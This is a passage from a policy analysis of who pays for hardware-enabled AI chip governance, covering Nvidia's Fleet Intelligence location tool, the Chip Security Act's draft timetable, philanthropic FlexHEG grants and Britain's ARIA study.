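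Nvidia bears the cost of writing the software and running the service, since customers pay nothing for it. Even the top of CSIS's cost range for a comparable scheme would be a very small share of the roughly $12.9 billion Nvidia spent on research and development in the year ending January 2025. Nvidia also sends people to customers' sites to check that chips are still there, which probably costs more per chip than the software does. Customers contribute staff time and reveal more about their operations than they otherwise would.

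Nvidia has also released the software as open source. Buyers can inspect what it collects, which partly addresses the worry about backdoors, and rivals can learn from it. This is a small public good of the kind firms are expected to underprovide. But Nvidia has kept the most valuable part to itself, because only Nvidia can vouch for the keys inside its chips.

The new requirement applies to "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. Stanciuc reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, uses the records in its audits. American clouds are exempt, and so, apparently, are foreign companies that buy servers for their own use. A smuggler could therefore avoid the requirement by posing as an ordinary business, and a dishonest neocloud could switch the software off. An inspector could investigate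 when the software stops reporting, but Nvidia's description of the requirement mentions no penalty for switching it off.

### Security features that customers wanted

Nvidia paid for confidential computing for more ordinary commercial reasons. The H100, announced in 2022, was its first GPU with this feature. Suppose a hospital wants to run an AI model on patient records using a machine rented from a cloud company. The hospital's program runs inside a protected virtual machine on the main processor. Before sending any records, the program requests a signed report from the GPU and uses it to check that the GPU is genuine and has approved firmware. The two processors then set up a shared key and encrypt everything that passes between them. The GPU also blocks the rest of the machine from reading its protected memory, so the cloud company's staff can't see the records.

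Jianwei Zhu and colleagues, in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), found that the encryption slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%, and that the slowdown almost disappeared for larger models. Several of the researchers worked at Phala, which sells this kind of computing, so they had an interest in finding a small slowdown.

Fleet Intelligence benefited from this work. According to Reuters, Nvidia's location feature uses the GPUs' confidential-computing functions and was due first on Blackwell, the generation after the H100, because Blackwell has better attestation. Representative Foster, a former physicist, had told Reuters in 2025 that much of the technology for tracking chips was already in Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed. Nvidia could offer a location tool cheaply because customers had already paid for the hardware it uses.

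But customers have not paid for protection against the machine's owner. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They built a device from less than $1,000 of parts, inserted it between a server's memory and its main processor, and recorded the encrypted traffic to recover the secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use to sign attestation reports. With those keys, an attacker can make AI work appear to be running under Nvidia's GPU protection when it is unprotected.

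Intel and AMD regard physical attacks like this as outside what the products promise.

### What moved Nvidia

Nvidia had Fleet Intelligence for almost a year before requiring anyone to use it, so the cost of the software can't explain the delay. Political pressure on Nvidia grew a great deal during that time.

The pressure had started earlier in Congress, where eight House members introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025 in response to reports of smuggling into China, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had claimed that there was "no evidence" of diversion, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Wccftech has since reported an allegation that the server maker Supermicro smuggled $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China using fake servers. Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on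 3 December 2026 that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

In 2025 Nvidia also lobbied, with White House backing, to remove the Gain AI Act, an earlier chip-export measure, from the defence bill. Senator Jim Banks told Huang at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the act. If Banks is right, Nvidia spent about as much opposing it as CSIS estimates it might cost to run location servers for a year.

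*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) covers a rule on remote access to chips that the Commerce Department released on 16 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it can take effect before the agency has dealt with public comments.

The rule deals with remote rental, which location checks cannot detect. A regulator would need identity checks on the cloud provider's customers or some form of workload attestation.

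Even so, the rule may create demand for location checks. According to Martin, companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped customers get approval. He also complained that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced a new layer of compliance.

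Rudometkin's comment is good evidence that buyers will accept a governed chip in return for better market access, but nobody has promised them that access. Wang (2026) reports in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* that the rule gives Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards. A reseller could therefore install the tool and still not get a licence.

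On 21 November the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the proper restrictions were already in place, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Nvidia announced its requirement nine days later, the day before Huang was due to face House committees. The requirement was part of a compliance overhaul that also included a new chief compliance officer and support for writing the remote-access rule into law. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that described the overhaul as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

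Nvidia may also have become less worried that tracking would put off Chinese buyers, because it has mostly given up on the Chinese market. Faisal reports that the company has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in its latest quarter.

The timing suggests that the threat of a mandate can produce some of the spending that a mandate would. That spending may not last, because Nvidia can narrow or drop a company policy once Congress turns to other issues. No outside body has the power to check how strictly Nvidia applies such a policy.

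### The Chip Security Act

A law would take that choice away from Nvidia. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026. Its sponsor, Bill Huizenga of Michigan, said the bill had benefited from industry feedback and the administration's technical assistance (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

The same month, the Semiconductor Industry Association objected that the tracking requirements might be infeasible. But Foster told MIT Technology Review, in an article published on 12 November, that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could meet them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), the magazine noted that this private admission went further than anything Nvidia had said publicly. Foster did not ask the representatives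 why Nvidia wasn't adopting tracking tools voluntarily, Newsroom America reported.

Eighteen days later, Nvidia's own announcement made it much harder for the association to call location checks untested, because a tool that performs them runs on more than 100,000 GPUs. The association could fairly answer that the tool has so far been used with willing customers, and that other chipmakers would have to build their own. But the bill would also accept site inspections and company attestations, and inspectors don't need new technology to count servers.

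Supporters then tried to attach the Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress could hardly refuse to pass. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that lawmakers were moving to include it along with two other measures. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. The House passed its version of the defence bill that month by only 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

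Faisal reports that Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose agreement the negotiators needed, endorsed the three measures on 3 December. The Act was still not law on 5 December, when Banks told a defence forum that passing the chip measures was "what we're about to do", according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing, according to Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026). That looks a little low now that the negotiators have agreed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that President Trump would have to sign this one almost regardless of what it contained. The wording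 is less certain than the passage, because the negotiators had not released their text when Faisal wrote on 4 December, though they were expected to do so within days.

The best guide to the likely wording is the version Huizenga offered in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It sets the following timetable for the Commerce Department.

| Step | Deadline | Date if enacted on 31 December 2026 |
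|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on mechanisms, costs and incentives | 210 days after enactment | 29 July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days after enactment | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule for exported chips | 1 year after enactment | 31 December 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | 2 years after enactment | 31 December 2028 |
| Last date to require what that assessment recommends | 2 years after the assessment | 31 December 2030 |

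The June version is weaker than the March one in at least one important respect. The March text that Rehman quotes required mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires them only as far as they are consistent with the recommendations in the Commerce Department's own report, so the department will not have to require much if it recommends little.

### What the June text would pay for

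The June text would require the Commerce Department to analyse what the mechanisms cost and to "develop incentives" for the whole industry to adopt them. The department's report would also have to identify research that could make the mechanisms more robust, and incentives to promote that research.

In the later assessments, the department would also estimate the cost of each method of preventing tampering, its effect on the chip's performance and its risk of introducing new vulnerabilities. It would then estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat the method on a large scale. This would help fill the largest gap in the existing cost estimates, which barely cover adversarial testing. But to produce a credible figure, somebody would have to buy chips and attack them, and the amendment authorises no money for this. It only requires the department to "identify and support" research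 where necessary.

The text does not define incentives either. One possible incentive is easier access to export markets, because the department would have to report any recommendations for relaxing controls on chips that carry a mechanism. But the department could decline to make a recommendation or to act on one.

The most important clause for hardware, near the end of the section, states that nothing in the section would direct the Commerce Department to mandate a location check that "requires physical changes to hardware". A chipmaker could comply with software like Fleet Intelligence, and some exporters could comply through audits or attestations without any new feature on the chip. If the clause survives, the Act could become law without giving anyone a reason to pay for changing chips to verify location.

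The same list covers kill switches, geofencing and anything else that might hinder how a chip works, so the Act would not direct anyone to build offline licensing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund tells critics that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The June wording is weaker. The section does not direct the department to require such features, but it does not prohibit them either, and it leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact.

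The hardware clause covers location verification, not tamper protection. The department could require stronger mechanisms after its later assessments, and these might include better key storage or a tamper-evident enclosure. But a chipmaker deciding today has to give little weight to that possibility, because the first assessment could be two years away and the requirement up to two years after that. The department could also waive the requirement if it found that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and met further conditions. If a chipmaker waited until the end of 2030 and then took 1 to 4 years to change its designs, the range Petrie and Aarne give, the new chips would appear between the end of 2031 and the end of 2034.

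The Act would also not cover chips inside the United States. Data-centre operators there would get governed chips only if manufacturers found it simpler to make one version for everyone. That is plausible for firmware but much less certain for an enclosure that adds to the price.

### Firms that would profit from a mandate

Some companies have the opposite incentive to a chipmaker's, because a mandate would create their market. Lucid Computing, a start-up led by Kristian Rönn, offers software that verifies where AI chips are. It would have many more customers if every exported chip needed a check. Auditors could benefit at least as much, since the June text accepts periodic inspections of the buyer's site.

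Private investment is much more visible in confidential computing, which companies buy without any mandate. Anjuna raised $30 million in 2021, and in 2022 Opaque Systems raised $22 million and Fortanix raised $90 million. Together they raised $142 million, more than Petrie and Aarne's range of $10 million to $100 million for a whole programme of retrofits. These investments show that investors will fund hardware-based security when it has buyers, but the comparison overstates private support for chip governance, because these firms sell data protection to banks, hospitals and other companies, and Fortanix also sells products such as key management.

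A start-up that depends on a mandate is a much riskier investment. On the June timetable, it might have to survive until the end of 2027 before the first requirement took effect. The Commerce Department might then choose inspections over software, or Nvidia's free tool might satisfy the rule.

Independence may be the security vendors' strongest selling point, since a regulator has reason to want someone other than Nvidia running the landmark servers. An outside verifier still needs Nvidia's help to confirm which key belongs to which chip. Vendors also have a conflict of interest, so their assurances that verification is ready deserve roughly the same scepticism as the chip industry's claims that it may be infeasible.

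### How far the industry's own money has reached

Nvidia has funded software location checks through to deployment with its own money. Fleet Intelligence could skip most of the chip integration stage because it uses security functions that were already in the silicon. It has not been shown to withstand an owner determined to defeat it, which is the test that matters for smuggling. A check that works on 100,000 GPUs belonging to willing customers may fail on the few thousand that a regulator most wants to find.

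Chipmakers have also built confidential computing into their chips. It is the better counterexample to the claim that they won't pay, because it shows that a chipmaker will alter its most valuable product to improve security when customers want the result. Independent researchers have tested it too, and TEE.fail shows how cheaply an owner with physical access can bypass it.

Enclosures and guarantee processors for AI chips are much further behind. Some of the parts exist, such as IBM's enclosures and Caliptra, but no chipmaker has announced a plan to combine them into anything like FlexHEG. A company might be doing this work in private, but if so, regulators are giving it no credit and outsiders can't learn from the results.

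The cheapest next step would be to attack what Nvidia has already deployed. A laboratory could rent or buy the GPUs, read the open-source code, and try to make a chip in one country appear to be in another. It could start without Nvidia's permission, although it would learn more with design documents and samples. Nvidia has little to gain from publishing the results, so someone else would probably have to fund the work.

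## Philanthropic grants

Donors are well placed to pay for an attack on Nvidia's location tool because they don't need a customer for the results and needn't mind if the results embarrass a chipmaker. Since 2024, two organisations have run funding calls specifically for HEMs. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, offered $2 million to $10 million for a wider range of mechanisms. These sums are tiny for the chip industry, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund had chosen its recipients before the Chip Security Act was introduced.

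### The Survival and Flourishing Fund round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which calls itself a "virtual fund", collects and assesses applications to help donors decide where to give. Most of the money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In its 2024 call, *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)*, the fund expected to grant $1 million to $4 million. It wanted to raise FlexHEG components from readiness levels 2–4 to level 6 or 7 within 12 months and to have a documented prototype at the end.

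Besides the guarantee processor and the enclosure, the fund asked for a power source that works offline, because otherwise an attacker could unplug the machine and open it while the sensors had no power. O'Gara and colleagues describe an alternative that doesn't need a battery. Every enclosure leaves the factory with slight irregularities, and the chip can derive its secret key from measurements of them. Tampering changes the measurements, so the chip can no longer derive the key.

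Four recommenders each estimated how much good extra money would do at each project, then revised their estimates after talking to one another. The donors stated how much they wanted to rely on each recommender, software used these weightings and the estimates to suggest grants, and the donors made final adjustments. The fund designed this process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everybody finds acceptable.

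According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's published results for the call, Tallinn was to provide $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI) $1 million, and the entrepreneur Blake Borgeson $0.4 million.

| Recipient | Type | Recommended grant |
|---|---|---|
| Amodo Design | Company | $1,229,000 |
| Earendil, Security Layers Project | Company | $778,000 |
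| Earendil, Standards Infrastructure Project | Company | $564,000 |
| University of Southern California | University | $512,000 |
| TamperSec | Company | $461,000 |
| Oregon State University | University | $271,000 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | Universities | $233,000 |
| Mila | Research institute | $29,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | Non-profit | $22,000 |

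Companies were allotted 74% of the grant money, and none of them is a chipmaker. All of Tallinn's money was meant for companies, while the Future of Life Institute's was for universities and non-profits, probably because a charity can fund those more easily. The fund warned that some grants might fall through, so the amounts it paid may differ.

In 2024, Tallinn also gave $900,000 for FlexHEG prototypes outside this round, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* page. Saturn Data received $500,000, Jacob Lagerros received two grants of $100,000 each, and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the web forum LessWrong, received $200,000. Together with the round, these grants total about $5 million, of which Tallinn gave 72%.

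### What the grants have produced

The results are easiest to trace for two of the smaller grants. The $233,000 for Worcester Polytechnic and UMass Amherst probably contributed to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the two universities. They studied whether an inspector could tell that a GPU was busy without trusting either the GPU or its host computer. Their method gives the GPU a task and times the answer, which should come late if the GPU is secretly doing something else.

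They tried four kinds of task:

- A guessing puzzle, where the GPU searches for an input that gives a rare output. If each guess succeeds with probability *p*, it needs 1/*p* guesses on average, so the inspector can choose how much work to demand.
- A long chain of squarings, where each step needs the result of the one before. Extra processors don't help with this.
- Large matrix multiplications, which use the same circuits as AI models.
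- A memory test. The GPU has to hold a big block of data, and at random moments the inspector asks it for a short fingerprint of that block. An owner who has moved the block to the computer's slower main memory, to make room for an AI model, will answer late.

The memory test worked best. On an H100 with a 60 GB block, moving the data caused a delay of over 350 milliseconds, which made cheating very easy to spot. When the researchers ran a model with 72 billion parameters at the same time, it pushed part of the block out of the GPU's memory and the answers slowed visibly. The memory test had almost no effect on power use or the speed of the AI work, while the other tests used noticeably more power, and the puzzles and squarings also slowed the AI work. But 60 GB is three quarters of the memory on a standard H100. An owner who sets that much aside for the test can't also run a large model,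 so the test seems best suited to chips that are supposed to be idle or doing small jobs.

Monfared and colleagues did not set thresholds for a suspicious delay or measure the tests' false-alarm rate, so the work is perhaps at level 3 or 4, well short of the fund's target. It isn't a FlexHEG component, since it uses no guarantee processor or enclosure. The grant was still within the rules because the fund had invited proposals for better ways to do the same job. An inspector needs nothing from Nvidia to use the method.

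TamperSec is closer to the original plan. In a hiring notice on LessWrong, jonathan h wrote that the company develops physical enclosures to stop attackers from modifying AI chips, stealing model weights or disabling governance mechanisms. It was looking for two engineers and someone to develop the business. TamperSec could find customers without a mandate, since AI companies want to protect their weights. It will need customers or another donor, because Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting tamper-evident housings to data-centre hardware takes 2 to 10 person-years, and TamperSec's grant pays for less than two at the $250,000 per person-year assumed earlier.

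Ansari's taxonomy, published more than a year after the fund chose its recipients, still rates FlexHEG at level 2 or 3. That rating is for the whole system, while the fund's target was for components, but the target was probably never realistic. Petrie and Aarne think a basic enclosure could take 1 to 3 years, and level 6 on the five-stage scale means that independent attackers have already tested the design. Few grants of this size could pay for both building something and seriously trying to break it.

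### Longview's call

Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* was open until 6 June 2025. Longview sought prototypes, enclosures that fit existing GPUs, adversarial testing, workshops, and possibly a new organisation devoted to building flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs).

For location verification, Longview asked for a system of landmark servers accurate to about 100 to 500 km. An early prototype already existed, and Longview listed its weaknesses, including slow response times, which it hoped to reduce to under 5 milliseconds. By the *ct*/2 rule, a 5-millisecond reply puts a chip within 750 km of one landmark, so reaching the desired accuracy would still take several landmarks or calibration against real internet routes. The prototype also trusted the computer's main processor, and Longview wanted the GPU to sign the replies itself.

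Nvidia was in a much better position to build this feature, and six months after the deadline it was developing its own location service, as The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports. An outside prototype is now much less useful as engineering, though it could still serve as an independent check or work for chips from other makers.

Nvidia has less reason to build some of the other items on Longview's list. One is a secure bandwidth limiter, which slows traffic leaving the machines that hold a model's weights. The weights fill hundreds of gigabytes, while a model's written answers are tiny. At a limit of one megabyte per second, a thief would need almost six days to copy a 500-gigabyte model. Such a limit is simple to write in software but hard to protect from an insider, so Longview also proposed contests in which some teams build limiters and others try to defeat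 them. Another item is a set of data-centre sensors that measure power use, heat or electromagnetic emissions, so that these readings can be used to estimate whether the chips are training a model or running one.

Longview was more realistic about attackers than the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which wanted mechanisms that even a state would find unattractive to attack on a large scale. Longview concentrated on covert attackers, one of the three kinds that CNAS distinguishes. It thought regulators could check ordinary companies without hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs), but probably couldn't stop a hostile state that didn't mind getting caught.

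The plans for adversarial testing are the most useful part of the call, because nobody else has offered much funding for that stage. Longview was prepared to fund a dedicated team, a closed competition among vetted experts, or an open contest. It was especially interested in flaws in the silicon itself, which a chipmaker can fix only in the next generation. It also wanted testers to provide convincing evidence when they failed to break something, which is harder than reporting a successful attack.

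The proposed FlexHEG organisation would have had its own engineers and aimed to build a working system in 2 to 3 years. Longview suggested $2 million to $10 million to start it, the same range as for the entire call, so one such grant could have used up most of the budget.

It is much harder to find out what Longview Philanthropy paid for. In a review of the year on the Effective Altruism Forum, Longview wrote that it had directed over $50 million in 2025 across all its causes and helped to "catalyze" hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) as a field. Its private *Frontier AI Fund* supported 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025, but Longview offers the report on those grants to potential donors of more than $100,000. Donors may have good reasons for privacy, but it makes it difficult for other funders to see what still needs money and for anyone else to judge whether the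 call for proposals worked.

Longview also ran a fund open to any donor, with more than 2,000 donors and over $3.5 million in grants since 2022. According to the *Emerging Challenges Fund* page, Longview is closing it in 2026 and plans to publish a final report on the grants.

### Other money from donors

The Survival and Flourishing Fund didn't repeat its dedicated round in 2025. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommended grants, with special tracks for fairness and freedom but none for FlexHEG. Some of the money was for organisations that study chip governance among other subjects, including $1.02 million for a RAND policy centre and $572,000 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. These grants are for general support, so the recipients need not spend any of the money on hardware. The fund has since announced a 2026 round.

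The Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit, gives $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year, mostly in grants of $10,000 to $300,000. Its *Request for Proposals* for AI security includes hardware attestation and tamper-proof logging, but as part of a plan for decentralised computing. The past projects it describes covered cryptographic theory, tests of hacking ability, security training and a database of incidents. The institute also warned that it was changing the programme's focus and would support only a few exceptional projects in its third-quarter round. A small team could perhaps get a prototype funded this way, but a hardware company would need several such grants.

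The Future of Life Institute has itself built a demonstration with the start-up Mithril Security, described in *Hardware Backed Compute Governance*. In it, the owner of a valuable AI model leases the model to a customer it doesn't trust. The underlying security features were already on sale, and the institute complained that few people had used them to build governance tools. Projects like this are cheap and probably a good use of a small grant, because they show what existing chips can do.

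### How the terms shape the work

A researcher who wanted to put a guarantee processor into new silicon would have struggled to get money from either call. Longview openly preferred firmware and retrofits that could be ready within 1 to 5 years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had no such preference, but it wanted results within a year, and a new generation of AI chips takes about two years to arrive. Both approaches make sense for donors who can't influence a chipmaker's plans and think powerful AI may come soon, but they leave the most secure option with the least attention.

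Longview required proposals to work with current hardware, specifically leading Nvidia GPUs. This stops teams from designing for chips that don't exist, but Nvidia will have released at least one new generation by the time a three-year project finishes. A funder could reduce the problem by asking each team to explain which parts of its design would still work on a different chip.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund required recipients to release their work openly by default, under licences that let anybody copy and sell it. A chipmaker can then put a grantee's code into a closed product without paying. This suits a donor who wants the technology adopted, but it is less attractive to a start-up, which has to earn its money from hardware or services. The fund made an exception for designs that publication might make less secure, such as tamper-evident parts. That exception may be necessary,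 but it conflicts with the argument that rival governments could trust a FlexHEG because they could inspect all of it. Longview also strongly preferred open release, though it would consider companies with a viable plan to sell their technology.

Allowing companies to apply was important because they employ many of the engineers who know how to build enclosures and circuit boards. Both funders offered money without taking a share of the business. Longview accepted applicants from anywhere, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund could pay companies and individuals only in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Charities elsewhere could apply, possibly under stricter conditions. The fund's money for a mechanism meant to support a treaty with China would therefore go mostly to engineers in four allied countries.

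The Survival and Flourishing Fund also offered extra payments to teams that finished by agreed dates, and said it would often rather spend more to get a result sooner. Applications were due in October 2024, with awards expected by the end of December. Longview asked for a first submission of at most 300 words and aimed to decide within three months of a full application. Speed is an advantage of philanthropic funding, but a team paid to meet a deadline can do so with an impressive demonstration and postpone the slow work of attacking it. A funder could avoid this by withholding part of the bonus until an outside laboratory has tried to break the prototype.

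The fund asked applicants to specify what they would deliver and when, but its public list describes every grant as "general support" for an organisation or project. Outsiders therefore can't compare what a team promised with what it produced.

### Where grants run out

If Longview spent everything it had offered, the two organisations' dedicated funding totals between $7 million and $15 million. Petrie and Aarne budget $10 million to $100 million for a full retrofit programme. The gap is smaller for labour alone, since the funding would pay for 28 to 60 person-years and their estimates add up to about 40 to 90. But the donors divided their money among many teams, and much of Longview's list had nothing to do with FlexHEG. Spending it all on labour would also leave nothing for test chips or for hardware to destroy. At the prices implied by the smuggling estimates, ten GPUs cost $360,000 to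 $500,000, about as much as TamperSec's entire grant.

Chip integration is out of reach for philanthropic grants. CSIS puts the cost of designing a leading AI chip at more than $500 million, so $15 million would cover at most 3% of one design. Nvidia alone spent about $35 million a day on research in the year ending January 2025. Adding one feature costs far less than designing a whole chip, and a very rich donor could perhaps cover it. But a donor can't buy space on Nvidia's next chip if Nvidia doesn't want to sell it. If a chipmaker is held back mainly by fear of mandates and lost customers, a larger grant won't persuade it.

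Deployment is also difficult to fund with grants, because the costs recur every year. CSIS estimates that a network of landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A donor could run a small one for a while, and Longview was interested in applicants who could offer location checks as a service. But a government that relies on the checks needs to know that someone will still be paying for them in 2035.

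Grants fit the early stages much better. Philanthropic budgets are roughly the size of the hypothetical $20 million first stage, which was worth paying for despite a three-in-four chance of failure. A company without a customer struggles to justify such a bet, and a government department may struggle to explain three failures out of four. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, by contrast, needed only one enthusiastic recommender to make a grant.

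### Few donors, and some of them advocates

Relying on one donor for 72% of the known FlexHEG money is risky. Tallinn has many other interests, and a small company that depends on him may not survive a year in which he prefers to fund something else. The fund seems aware of this. In 2025 it began offering some of its money as matching pledges, which it pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere, and one stated aim was to diversify funding. These pledges are less useful to a company building an obscure security enclosure than to organisations that can attract other donors.

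The people paying for the technology also often write the case for it, which is awkward. Aidan O'Gara is Longview's programme officer for AI and lead author of the HEMs paper cited throughout the earlier sections, which Longview's call cites in support. Tallinn gave Longview $700,000 in 2024. That year he also gave $1 million to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which defends the Chip Security Act, and a further $772,000 was recommended for the fund in the 2025 round. Tallinn has therefore supported engineers who are trying to show that the mechanisms work, an adviser that recommends them to other donors, and lobbyists who want Congress to require them.

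None of this is improper, and most people who fund research think their subject matters, as cancer charities do. It becomes a problem if the same people also decide whether a prototype has succeeded, because they have reasons to continue that are unrelated to the evidence.

Donors show some signs of tolerating disagreement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund invited projects that challenged the assumptions behind FlexHEG, and Monfared and colleagues argue that hardware security features of the kind FlexHEG builds on have repeatedly failed. Outside these two calls, Georgetown's CSET began in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work, yet CSET's 2026 assessment of location verification is one of the more sceptical ones. The best safeguard would be for somebody with no stake in the technology to commission the attacks on it, and for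 the results to be published whatever they are.

### Working without the chipmaker

The most serious objection to these grants is that outsiders lack the designs, documentation and signing keys they would need to change how an AI chip works. Longview acknowledges that the big chipmakers may design and manufacture hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) themselves, and it asked applicants to explain how their work would matter in that case, for example by selling a product to chipmakers, proving that an idea is feasible, or answering a question that future developers will face. These aims are sensible, but each depends on a chipmaker or legislator taking an interest later.

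The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, was another recipient in the 2025 round, with up to $1.6 million, most of it in matching pledges. Its paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes network taps, which record the traffic between machines in a data centre. Inspectors would then check random samples of those records on isolated computers. The two sides would not need to agree on a chip they both trust, because the devices that matter for security would be much simpler than an AI chip.

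*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) takes a similar approach and states its limits. The method provides raw evidence of how a cluster uses its computing power, but others must judge whether that use complies with the rules. It also does not address undeclared clusters. A smuggler's data centre would have no tap on its network, so the method suits a treaty with inspections better than it suits export control. For smuggled chips, someone still has to make the chips report their location, and only the chipmaker can do that well.

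The people closest to FlexHEG have reached a similar conclusion about private money. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple call for a dedicated research effort with public backing, either a focused organisation or a programme like those of DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. Longview also had a DARPA programme in mind for tamper resistance, and offered to pay someone to work out what it would need to do.

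## Government research programmes

Governments have spent very little on chip governance itself, although they could easily afford the $10 million to $100 million retrofit programme that Petrie and Aarne describe. Britain paid for a detailed study of FlexHEG. The United States spends far more on secure processors, anti-tamper materials and semiconductor research. Some of the results might be reusable for chip governance, but most protect a chip's owner rather than check on the owner.

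### The FlexHEG study

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British government funder that backs risky projects it thinks are unlikely to succeed without its support. It commissioned a three-part study of FlexHEG, published in April 2025. The first two parts are the overview by Petrie and colleagues and the engineering roadmap by Petrie and Aarne. The third, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), is about how states that distrust each other could come to rely on the same chips.

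Petrie and colleagues recommend starting with existing parts. Engineers would turn Caliptra or something similar into a guarantee processor that any chipmaker could copy. They would use the attestation features of today's GPUs to verify simple claims, beginning with how much computation went into training a model. They would also try specialised seals and cameras for machines already in data centres. ARIA commissioned the plan for this work, so the commission belongs to the design study stage.

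The study also includes a simple model of why a government might want the technology. Suppose several states agree to limit AI development and use governed chips to check on one another. The agreement is stable if a state that cheats has at most a 75% chance of winning the race that follows, if an uncoordinated race carries at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and if winning is no more than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the present balance of power. These numbers roughly cancel out. If losing is worth nothing and complying is worth 1, cheating is worth

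0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01.

Better verification lowers a cheating state's 75% chance of winning, because the state gains less of a lead if its rivals catch it early. If faster detection cut that chance to 60%, cheating would be worth only 0.81. The model leaves a lot out, and nobody knows the real values, but it shows why a state might pay for verification even if it didn't want to control anyone's chips.

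David Dalrymple, who came up with the original FlexHEG concept, was one of the overview's four authors. He also ran Safeguarded AI, the ARIA programme closest to FlexHEG, so ARIA did not get an outsider's opinion. The overview still states the technology's limits plainly. For example, a guarantee processor could detect that an AI model was searching for flaws in some software, but it could not determine whether the user meant to repair or exploit them.

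### What ARIA funded next

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme and lists 22 theory projects on subjects such as probabilistic programs and the mathematics of diagrams. None of them makes chips or enclosures, so the published projects give no sign that the programme went on to build the hardware. Other ARIA programmes might have paid for some.

The programme has also changed direction. In early 2024 it aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks it. Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the FlexHEG overview, now directs the programme. Her revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), gives two reasons for the change. AI had improved faster than ARIA expected, so the programme moved £18 million from training AI models to building mathematical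 tools. International agreement on the gatekeeper had also become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient, with cybersecurity first.

That £18 million is more than the two donor calls for hardware-enabled mechanisms could have paid out combined. Neither of Ammann's reasons concerns the hardware, and she and Dalrymple have since called for a dedicated research effort on hardware-based verification. Her reasons therefore do not suggest that a government looked closely at FlexHEG and decided against it, which would be a stronger warning than a chipmaker's refusal to pay. Her second reason is still bad news for FlexHEG, because its most ambitious uses also depend on international agreement.

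The programme's new tools for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, could help with one part of a governed chip. Ammann's examples of possible applications include processors and firmware. In HACMS, an earlier DARPA programme, formally verified software withstood sustained attack by testers, including on a helicopter with people on board. Formal verification has always been slow and expensive for large systems, and ARIA hopes AI will change that.

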